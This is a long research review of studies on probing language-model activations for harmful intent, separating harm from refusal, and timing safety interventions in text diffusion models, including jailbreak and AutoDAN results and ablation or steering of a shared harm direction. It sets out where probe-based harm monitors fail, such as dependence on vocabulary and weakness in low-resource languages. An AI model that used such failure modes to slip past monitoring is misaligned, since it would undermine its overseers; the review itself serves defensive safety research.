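*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) draws on earlier probing studies that found word identity and punctuation in the early layers, sentence meaning in the middle layers, and the purpose of a text in the late layers. If harmful intent is part of a text's purpose, probes should find it in the late layers. Comparing layers takes little compute, because a single pass of a prompt through the model yields activations at every layer.

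A language model passes every token of the prompt through all its layers before it writes the first word of its reply, then passes each new word through all of them again, so its layers are not stages of generation. A next-scale image model stopped at its fourth grid has produced a rough version of the whole picture, while a language model stopped at layer 8 of 32 has produced at best a poor guess at one word.

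The usual set-up also guarantees that the curve will rise. Most studies probe only the last token of the prompt, which in a chat model is often a formatting token that is the same for every prompt. Before the first layer, that token's vector is identical for harmful and benign prompts, so a probe there has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens. A single position can gain information about the prompt from one layer to the next, even though the layer as a whole can't. A rising curve may therefore show only at which layer the information reached the last token.

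### Curves that rise with depth

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, followed social media posts through four small models. One dataset, X-Sensitive, gave them 200 posts about self-harm and 200 with no sensitive content of any kind. The other, SH-Detection, gave them 600 posts, half of them about self-harm. They fitted a linear probe to the last token of each post at every layer:

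| Model | Layers | Best layer, X-Sensitive | AUROC | Best layer, SH-Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 28 | 0.703 | 27 | 0.923 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16 | 16 | 0.808 | 16 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28 | 28 | 0.804 | 27 | 0.972 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 34 | 0.817 | 34 | 0.969 |

The probe always performs best at the last layer or the one before it. On X-Sensitive, it missed self-harm posts that used figurative language, came from a legal or news context, or referred to pop culture. It wrongly flagged mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The wrongly flagged posts use the vocabulary of distress although their writers are not in distress, so even at its best layer the probe seems to depend heavily on vocabulary. This casts some doubt on whether late layers represent what a writer means.

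The layer where self-harm and control posts separate most depends on the measure. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also computed the distance between the average self-harm post and the average control post, relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, this distance was greatest at layer 14, while the probe's AUROC kept rising until layer 27. The direction from one average to the other also rotates with depth. Its cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. Between the first and last thirds of a network it was only 0.14 to 0.38, so a detector fitted at an early layer would be of little use at a late one.

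Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a separate harm direction at every layer of four larger models and measured the cosine between that direction and the prompt's last token. On a random sample of 500 prompts, the average cosine rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for benign ones. They interpret the rise as the model gradually resolving intent.

Their own results leave room for doubt. Each layer has its own direction, so cosines from different layers don't share a common scale, and a rising average doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. Detection scores are more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, a detector using only the first ten layers reached an F1 of 80.4, compared with 84.2 for the middle third, 84.9 for the last third and 86.3 for all layers. The all-layer detector still reached 77.2 when random directions replaced the fitted ones. On Mistral-7B,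 the middle third scored higher than the last third, at 84.7 compared with 83.8.

The explanation also fits poorly with the results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that jailbreaks hide their intent, so the harm signal builds up slowly over the layers. If so, jailbreaks should cross the detection threshold later than direct harmful requests. On Llama they crossed it much earlier, at layer 7 on average compared with layer 14. This fits better with a signal from surface form, since jailbreaks often have elaborate, recognisable framing.

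The harm direction influenced behaviour mainly in the middle of the network. Interfering with it where the curve was steepest, usually around layers 14 to 18, changed Llama's refusal rate by 33.5 percentage points. The change was 5.5 points at layer 4 and only 6.5 at layer 30, although the projection onto the harm direction was highest in the late layers.

### Harder benign examples

The most direct test of such curves is to replace the benign prompts and see whether the best layer changes. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) did this with two models. The easy condition compared harmful requests from the AdvBench collection with everyday instructions from Alpaca. The hard condition used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts written to resemble them. (The paper's method section mistakenly describes the 200 as safe.)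 A classifier given only the length of each prompt had an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one.

The best layer moved from 13 to 23 out of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3 to 20 out of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. The English AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.997 in Qwen and to 0.998 in Aya, so a probe trained on the hard distinction can read it in both models too. Balani and Panda conclude that a real concept of harm takes more computation than a surface cue.

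The shift is large, but the early peaks are less precise than they look. When a probe scores 1.000, several layers may be practically tied, so the "best" one could be an arbitrary choice among them. The late peaks also don't show how well the hard prompts already separated at layer 13.

Balani and Panda then translated all the prompts into nine languages and applied the English probes without retraining:

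| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
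| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The concept of harm seems to carry over to almost every language when the negatives are easy, but with hard negatives the probe is close to guessing in Amharic and loses about a fifth of its AUROC in Swahili and Telugu. Bad translation can't explain all of this drop. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

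Tokenization may contribute to the drop, since Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. When the analysis accounts for tokenization, the link between the drop and a language's resource level is no longer statistically significant, though with nine languages the test is weak. Some of the drop could also come from late layers transferring worse between languages, since the hard probe sits 10 layers deeper than the easy one in Qwen and 17 deeper in Aya. Testing both sets of prompts at both layers would separate the effect of the layer from that of the prompts.

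Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used stricter negatives. Each harmful request had a harmless partner on the same topic and in a similar form, such as deploying malware against analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to 70 such pairs:

| Model | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmless partners flagged |
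|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 69% |

Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher than the harmless one 83% to 93% of the time. The probes ranked requests better within a topic than across topics, presumably because a harmless question about malware can score higher than a harmful request about something milder. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also flagged most of the harmless requests in the pairs.

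Schwarz took the benign prompts for the easy test from XSTest, which Balani and Panda used as their hard set. Schwarz compared these prompts with AdvBench requests, which look quite different, and at most 1.2% of the benign prompts caused false alarms. The difficulty of a benign set therefore depends on the harmful prompts it is compared with.

The activations still contained the fine distinction. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 across the three models tested. These classifiers used layers at roughly 40% to 55% of the models' depth, so a hard distinction can be detected before the late layers. But word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.955 on the same pairs, which suggests that even careful matching leaves some clues in the vocabulary.

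A measure that involves no training shows the same dependence on the benign set. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) converted the activations at eight depths into next-token predictions and recorded how uncertain these were at each position in the prompt. Their best score for two of the three models was the share of steps at which uncertainty moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. At about 69% of depth, its AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary benign ones averaged 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. The signal was strongest between 50% and 85% of depth and weaker at the last layer.

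The average AUROCs fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 against the benign prompts of JailbreakBench, which are designed to resemble harmful requests. On Llama and Qwen, a benign prompt scored as more harmful than a harmful one about 65% of the time. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC only to 0.5. They conclude that the score captures how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Prompt structure therefore shows up most clearly between 50% and 85% of depth in these models.

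### Unseen datasets and surface patterns

*False Sense of Security* (2025) argued against such probes in general. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, its probes were more than 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate, mostly above 95%. Probes trained on one collection of malicious questions recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two others.

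A further experiment replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions as benign. Rewording the same harmless content raised the figure to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical form of a malicious prompt.

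The low scores on new datasets are accuracies at a fixed threshold, which may have been in the wrong place. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They used 13 collections of prompts, nine of them with malicious examples, and tested a probe on each collection after training it without that collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 and averaged 0.898, so ranking transfers to new datasets much better than accuracy does. Their main text places the probes at about two thirds of each model's depth, but the appendix lists layer 31 for Llama, which has 32 layers.

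Their main experiment added a short instruction after the user's text. It asked the model to begin its answer by classifying the input, and the probe took its reading at the end of the instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so the user's reply didn't change. On Llama the effects were:

| Added instruction | Average AUROC | Malicious prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
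| None | 0.898 | 31% |
| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 22% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 23% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

Asking the model for a classification improved the ranking even when the labels were meaningless. Naming the real classes made a large difference, but only at the strict threshold. Gemma's AUROC rose about as much as Llama's, while Qwen's rose little because it started near the maximum. How well prompts separate at a given layer therefore depends partly on what the model is asked to do with them.

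David and Fomin offer this as a partial reply to the 2025 criticism. Meaningless labels contain no attack vocabulary, so the gain can't come from trigger words in the instruction. They don't answer the other half of the criticism, since their instruction is itself a fixed pattern, and they don't claim that the probe detects real harmfulness. Their benign examples were mostly ordinary chat and instructions, so the study tests new kinds of attack more than hard negatives.

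Schwarz's word-counting controls also partly address the concern that the probes only detect vocabulary. After training on the easy data, the controls fell to an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 on the matched pairs, while the activation probes still reached 0.70 to 0.86. The probes must have learned something beyond vocabulary, but not enough to set a usable threshold.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe that separates harmful from benign prompts may be detecting whether the model will refuse, because a well-behaved model refuses almost exactly the harmful prompts. A monitor that relies on such a probe would miss harmful requests that the model answers. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the last formatting token before the reply.

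Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Their statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

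Suppose both models have the same general score for how objectionable a prompt is, and this score predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7. Because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, the score predicts B's refusals with an AUROC of 0.3, and $\Pi$ is 0. $\Pi$ is positive only if each model's score tracks that model's own decisions.

$\Pi$ was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last formatting token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. In the first 30% of the layers, the formatting token was no more linked to refusal than the request token. Its link to refusal grew from about the middle of the network, and $\Pi$ was between 0.23 and 0.26 beyond 70% of depth.

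When separated from refusal, the harm signal was only slightly more accurate overall than a text classifier. On 2,248 prompts reworded so that the surface suggested the wrong class, a linear probe at the end of the request had an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for a classifier given only a general-purpose embedding of the text and trained on the same examples. The probe's advantage was larger on harmful requests wrapped in a justification, where it beat the text classifier by 0.11 in the median model and was ahead in all 15. The activations therefore contain information that the text classifier misses, but only the probes with 2,000 training examples per class could use it.

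Further training can also affect the two signals differently. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines copies of Llama-3.1-8B after further training on harmless data, which can weaken refusals as a side effect. In nine copies, compliance with harmful requests rose to between 34% and 59%. A probe fitted before the extra training still had an AUROC above 0.999 at the last token of the request. The separation between harmful and benign prompts was fully intact there, but only 27% to 34% of it remained at the last formatting token. Copies trained on school mathematics continued to refuse harmful requests and kept nearly all of the separation at both positions. An AUROC this high suggests that the benign prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones, but the difference between the two positions doesn't depend on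 that.

This distinction suggests another reading of Balani and Panda's late peak. They describe their probe as aimed at harmfulness, but they added the chat format with an empty reply and probed the last token, the position associated with refusal. Layer 23 of 28 is at 82% of Qwen's depth, well inside the range where activations at that position track whether the model will refuse. The hard prompts may therefore separate best at layer 23 because the activations by then reflect which ones the model will refuse. This would also help explain the drop in Amharic and Swahili, since models tend to refuse less reliably in such languages. Repeating the experiment at the last token of the request would show whether the late peak reflects harmfulness or refusal.

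### Earlier safety training

The separation also depends on how a model learned about harm. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The material included examples of refusals, harmful web pages rewritten with context and, in one version, a special tag on harmful text.

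Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from unsafe web text slightly better the earlier safety material was introduced in training. The effect was stronger with harm tags, unsurprisingly, since a model that learns to predict them is practically training as a harm classifier. The first and 13th layers showed similar trends but less separation overall. An earlier start also means more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of timing.

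With ordinary sampling, the models that received the material after 20% or 60% of training produced the fewest harmful completions, although the models that had it from the start separated harmful from benign text better. Introducing it from the start worked best when the sampling method used the tag to discard risky continuations.

### What a best layer can show

The best depth varies widely between these studies:

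| Prompts compared | Models | What the researchers measured | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Aya-Expanse-8B | Last token | 9% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B | Last token | 46% |
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Schwarz's five models | Maximum over all tokens | 34–75% |
| XSTest, unsafe and safe | Aya-Expanse-8B | Last token | 63% |
| XSTest, unsafe and safe | Qwen2.5-7B | Last token | 82% |
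| Self-harm and other posts | Four small models | Last token | 96–100% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary benign prompts | Three models | Trend in uncertainty | 50–85% |

Even for AdvBench and Alpaca, the best layer ranges from 9% to 75% of the way through the model. Two of those rows are for Qwen2.5-7B. Its best layer is 13 in Balani and Panda and 20 in Schwarz, who used a modified copy of the model and a different kind of probe. When almost every layer scores above 0.99, tiny differences determine which is best.

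Knowing the best layer still helps an engineer choose where to attach a probe, provided the model, token position and prompts match those in deployment. A shift in the best layer within one study, as in Balani and Panda's comparison, can also be informative if the full curves show that the shift is larger than the noise. Neither result shows at which layer the model detects harm or at which layer an edit would work.

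The first layer where a probe passes a fixed score on topic-matched prompts would be a better measure than the layer where the score peaks, because it does not depend on tiny differences between scores near the maximum. A text-only classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much of the probe's score comes from wording. Measuring at both the request token and the formatting token would help separate harmfulness from refusal.

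## Which denoising steps decide harmfulness in text diffusion models

Text diffusion models fill in an answer over many denoising steps. These steps are stages of generation, unlike the layers of an ordinary language model, so researchers can intervene at a chosen step, as they do with image models. Most safety research on text diffusion models uses two open models, LLaDA and Dream. Each has a base version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has learned to follow requests and refuse some of them.

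### How a text diffusion model fills in an answer

Generation starts from a row of mask tokens, which are blanks for the model to fill. At each step, the model looks at the prompt and the words already in place, and assigns a probability to every possible token in each blank. It keeps the few predictions it is most confident about and leaves the rest blank. With 128 blanks and 64 steps, it fills about two per step. It may choose the fortieth word before the first, and each word it places influences later predictions on both sides. A token normally stays in place once the model has fixed it, so later choices depend on earlier ones. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) call this "denoising-path dependence" in *DiffuGuard*.

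During training, masking keeps each token with probability $\alpha_t$ and hides it completely otherwise. This probability doesn't depend on the token's meaning, so "the" and "murder" are equally likely to be hidden. White noise on a photograph hides fine detail first, but masking does not. Any coarse-to-fine order in the finished model must therefore come from which blanks it fills first.

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, measured this order in a version of LLaDA with 100 billion parameters. For an answer of $n$ tokens, they computed

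$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of tokens that the model fixed in reading order and $D$ the pairs it fixed in reverse. In mathematics, reasoning and code, $\tau$ was above 0.8. Of the pairs fixed at different steps, at least nine in ten were therefore in reading order. On knowledge questions, the model tended to place a "structural backbone" first and fill in details later. Most practical systems also work in blocks, finishing perhaps 32 tokens before they start on the next 32.

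The order is thus partly left to right and partly grammatical skeleton first. But the grammatical skeleton is not a coarse version of the meaning, because "The crowd ___ the man with a ___" could become a rescue or a lynching.

A few models are designed to go from coarse to fine. *Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes one that gives each position a broad class of meanings, then narrows it to a word. *Next-Concept Modeling* (2026) describes one that predicts a learned hierarchy of codes, and notes that text has no natural counterpart to shrinking an image. The safety studies below all used ordinary masking, in which only a few words are in place after the early steps, but those words are final.

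### Fixing a refusal word at different steps

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested when a refusal has to begin. They ran 100 harmful prompts through the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. At one chosen step between 1 and 64, they checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the model's top prediction in any blank. If so, they locked that word in place and let the model finish.

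The earlier they did this, the fewer unsafe answers the models gave. The benefit faded after step 8 in the base models and was gone by about step 16 to 32 in the instruction-tuned models.

By step 32, the model may have filled most of the opening positions, so the refusal word lands further into the answer. In other runs, neither word is still a top prediction at any position, so the researchers change nothing. The benefit therefore fades because of where and how often they intervened, as well as when.

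*DiffuGuard* had avoided both problems in an earlier version of the test on the instruction-tuned LLaDA. It forced "Sorry" into the first position at steps 1 to 32 of 64, whether or not the model predicted it. Earlier insertion still worked better, and an early "Sorry" lowered the rate of harmful answers by 22.6 percentage points more than one inserted midway. But roughly half the answer is already fixed by step 32, and a new word can't change that half. A late "Sorry" could fail for that reason alone, regardless of when the harmful meaning took shape.

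Wang and colleagues also studied position separately. Before the first step, they placed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a 128-token answer:

| Position of the refusal sentence | Unsafe answers, LLaDA base | Unsafe answers, Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence inserted | 86% | 66% |
| Start of the answer | 8% | 11% |
| One eighth of the way through | 17% | 25% |
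| One quarter | 35% | 36% |
| Halfway | 35% | 49% |
| Three quarters | 42% | 60% |

Inserting a refusal three quarters of the way through the response before denoising starts still halves the unsafe answers from LLaDA, though it does little for Dream. An autoregressive language model would already have written the first three quarters by that point, but a diffusion model can adapt the earlier text to fit the refusal. In one example, the base model turned the opening into somebody else's question, so the inserted sentence read as a refusal to answer it. The paper concludes that early steps matter regardless of position. Its table shows that an early refusal can work from many positions, but not that the timing matters, because every refusal was present from the start. Testing the effect of timing would require inserting refusals at the same positions during later steps.

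In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions, but the models committed to one in only 4% and 2% of cases, respectively. In safe answers, they committed to one at least 98% of the time. In LLaDA, a refusal word remained the top prediction for about 21 steps in safe answers, compared with 7 in unsafe ones.

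The 98% figure is probably too high, because the list of refusal words for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", which are common in helpful answers. The researchers had removed words that also appeared in benign answers, but their benign prompts were programming problems, where such words are rare, so the negatives were again too easy. The difference in how long the signal lasted is harder to attribute to the word list, since the same list applied to both groups of answers.

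Their defence fixes a refusal word in place if it stays strong for three steps in a row within the first eight. Against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, it cut LLaDA's unsafe answers from 48% to 36%. On a different attack, the researchers varied how many early steps the defence could use. Without the defence, 8% of answers were unsafe. With it, 5% were unsafe when it could use two or four steps, 6% with eight, and 8% with 16 or 64.

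The comparison can't show which steps matter, although it appears to support a narrow early window. A defence that waits for three consecutive steps should never act within a window of two, so either the code differs from the description or the three-point gap is noise, which is quite possible with about 100 prompts.

### Checking the answer partway through

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a system that detects and rewrites harmful text during generation. The model writes 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. After the first block, a linear classifier reads the activations at the finished tokens. If it flags them, the system masks the whole block again, along with 80% of the prompt, and has the model rewrite both. Throughout generation, the system also pushes activations at the masked positions toward those typical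 of refusals, and pushes harder when the text so far looks more harmful.

Under an attack designed for diffusion models, 59.3% of Dream-7B's final outputs were harmful when the check ran 25% of the way through generation, compared with 76% when it ran at the end.

Here "25%" means that the first 32 tokens are complete and the other 96 are still blank. The result is therefore about how much of the answer exists, from left to right, and provides little information about noise levels within a block. The repair method also affects the outcome, because a late check that reopens only the first block, as the standard method does, leaves any harmful content in the other three blocks.

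Under the same attack and judge, the undefended model produced harmful output 64.3% of the time. The early check lowered this rate by only five points, to 59.3%, while the late check raised it to 76%. Much of the gap between the two checks seems to come from late repairs that increase harmful output.

Blocks after the first also contribute some of the harm, since checking after every block instead of once lowered harmful outputs on LLaDA from 59.3% to 52.6%. The additional checks doubled the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%, and the researchers decided the improvement was not worth it.

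The defence can also make the model refuse harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues raised the masked share of the prompt from 60% to 100%, harmful outputs fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, but refusals of benign prompts from XSTest rose from 13.2% to 17.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives 24% for the same model and test, down from 33% without the defence, so the settings or the counting must differ. The refusal rate also leaves out harmless but irrelevant answers, which the model may write when the whole prompt is masked because it has no access to the user's request.

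Within the first block, similarity to a "harmful" direction in LLaDA's activations was weak in the early denoising steps and strong in the last ones. The classifier runs on the finished block and reaches an AUROC of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream. As in image diffusion, the signal is clearest after much of the content is fixed. Remasking gets around this by making the content changeable again, much as TIDIER does by rewinding an image.

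### Steering away from unsafe text

Neither a refusal word nor a refusal direction can show much about harmful meaning apart from refusal. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, use examples of unsafe text instead, typically 500 to 1,000 of them. At each step, their method averages the examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the current draft, to get a probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ for each word in each blank. It then changes the model's own prediction $p$ to

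$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.6 and "help" 0.4, while the unsafe examples give 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the new weights are 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6, so the probability of "attack" drops from 60% to 20%.

Yusuf and colleagues had two models continue toxic passages from the web. Steering during the first quarter of the denoising steps reduced unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% in MDLM, a small text diffusion model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% in the base version of LLaDA. Steering that began later had little effect, and steering over more steps made the text worse without making it safer. The researchers take this as a sign that early steps set the "coarse semantic trajectory" and later ones refine the wording.

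However, the formula itself favours early steps. The strength $\beta$ depends on how well the draft matches the unsafe examples, and the method counts a blank as nearly a match at the start, when everything is blank. Each word that differs from an example then lowers $\beta$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\beta$ falls to about 4% of its starting value once a quarter of the blanks have been filled with words that don't match, and to about 0.2% once half have. A late window at the same setting is therefore a far weaker intervention. The researchers tried much higher settings, which could compensate, but comparing windows at equal $\beta$ would be a fairer test.

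The timing was different when they used the same method to stop MDLM from reproducing memorised passages of its training data. In that experiment, it helped to continue the correction until three quarters of the way through denoising. Exact wording may settle later than topic. The settings also went up to 128, compared with 1 for MDLM on toxic text, so the correction stayed much stronger in the later steps.

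### Harmful meaning or the decision to answer

Most of this evidence concerns whether the model answers or refuses. Nearly all safe answers from the instruction-tuned LLaDA, including 97% of those on one standard set of harmful requests, follow the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". "Safe" in such tests therefore almost means "refuses", a confusion that also affects probes on ordinary language models. The prompt contains the harmful topic before the first denoising step. In the terms of critical-window theory, the steps mainly determine whether the model will comply, and a refusal settles that in a few words.

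The Safety-Aware Denoiser provides better evidence about meaning. MDLM was not trained to refuse requests, so the drop in unsafe continuations probably reflects a change in what it wrote. However, the drop is only about six points, and its timing is uncertain because the strength of the steering was uneven.

In the instruction-tuned LLaDA, the same method cut refusals of harmful requests without an added attack from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful answers hardly changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Most of the new answers apparently engaged with the topic without giving harmful help. However, the refusal count relies on stock phrases, and a second classifier flagged more of the new answers than of the old ones. The researchers suspect that the style of the new answers triggered the classifier, but they acknowledge errors in both directions. Even so, an early intervention can evidently change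 whether the model refuses with little change in how often it gives harmful answers.

A better experiment would use two sets of prompts. The first would give the model no reason to refuse. For example, a story that opens with "A crowd, a man and a rope" could lead to a rescue or a lynching, and neither ending is a refusal. The second set would contain requests that the same model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. For both sets, the researcher would save the unfinished text at every tenth step and complete each saved version 50 times with fresh random choices, because a sampler that always picks the most likely word would give the same ending every time. Human readers would label the endings.

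Suppose 40% of the stories a model generates from scratch end in a lynching. If 40% of the completions from a partly denoised early draft of a lynching story also end that way, the draft has not made the harmful ending more likely. If 95% do, the ending is nearly settled. When completions from step 10 reproduce refusals 95% of the time but lynchings only 45% of the time, the early steps determine whether the model answers, and later steps determine the harmful meaning. If the lynching rate instead rose as early as the refusal rate, that would suggest that both are decided early.

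The researcher could also take finished stories, blank out a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the words, and let the model fill them in again. Sclocchi and colleagues did this kind of noising and denoising on ordinary text. Random blanks don't follow reading order, so this version would show whether the lynching depends on the opening words or on information spread through the story. It would also show how much of the innocent part remains when the lynching disappears.

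## Broad and narrow harm concepts as targets for detection and steering

A lynching story and a request for malware are both harmful but have little else in common, so anyone who builds a detector or a steering edit has to decide how broad its target should be. If all harm lay along one direction in activation space, a detector could measure activations along that direction, and an edit could push them back. If each kind of harm had its own direction, detection and steering would both need many directions.

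### Fifty-five harm probes

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, they trained a linear probe at every layer on the attention output. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten everyday instructions. On held-out data, accuracy averaged about 90% and AUROC about 0.97, and no kind of harm was much harder to detect than the others.

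To see how much the 55 probe directions differ, the researchers computed the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix of probe weights. Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge 0.95$$

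In every layer but the second-to-last, $K$ was 1, meaning that a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the total. The 55 probes in each of those layers therefore point in almost the same direction.

The model may still distinguish between kinds of harm. Suppose each of the 55 probes is the sum of a shared vector of length 5 and a private vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The first direction then accounts for 1,376 of the total squared length of 1,430, or 96%, and the effective rank is 1, even though each kind of harm has its own direction.

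The design of the probes also makes a shared direction more likely. Each probe was trained only to separate one kind of harm from everyday instructions, apparently the same ten every time. The weapons probe, for example, was never trained to separate weapons from scams, so all 55 probes could have learned whatever distinguishes the harmful dataset from ordinary instructions. When the researchers grouped the probes by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's categories no better than chance.

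The words that the probes score highest also suggest a shared cue. "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the" were among the top ten both for weapons at layer 16 and for data theft at layer 19. The probes also wrongly flagged harmless sentences, such as one about a chef's "cooking weapons" and one about a threat of thunderstorms.

### Removing and steering the shared direction

To remove a direction $w$ from an activation $x$, Shah and colleagues subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

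$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

They did this in five layers and tested the model on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Directions removed | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% |
| Dominant direction only | 91% | 60% |

A gain of two safe answers in 100 could easily be chance. In Qwen2-7B, the changes were just as small.

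Steering, which subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction from every activation and then rescaled the result to its original length, had a larger effect. The best setting made all 100 answers safe, though only 11 had been unsafe before steering. The researchers describe the resulting loss on MMLU as minor. AutoDAN, an attack that improves its prompts over many rounds, was a harder and more informative test. Steering cut the attack's success rate on Llama from 94% to 50%, but on Qwen2-7B the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

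These results don't show that the steering is selective. A safety classifier judged the answers, so a refusal and an irrelevant reply could both count as safe. MMLU doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless questions about weapons or fraud. The study also doesn't compare the results with steering in a random direction, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction.

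Shah and colleagues then trained new probes on activations from which they had removed each original probe's direction. Accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation, but a linear representation can also explain the result. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by 3 in one feature and by 4 in another, and the original probe uses only the first. Removing that feature leaves the difference of 4, which a new linear probe can use.

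The new probes also shared a dominant, though weaker, direction, which accounted for at least 84% of their total squared length in every layer. Llama's activations therefore distinguish these harmful prompts from everyday instructions along at least two directions. Removing the original directions may have had so little effect because the model could still use the others.

### A geometry for broad and narrow concepts

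*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise relation between a broad concept and the narrower ones within it. The theory concerns a language model's last step, which scores each possible next word $y$ as $h \cdot g(y)$, where $h$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is a fixed vector for that word. The word's probability is proportional to $e^{h \cdot g(y)}$.

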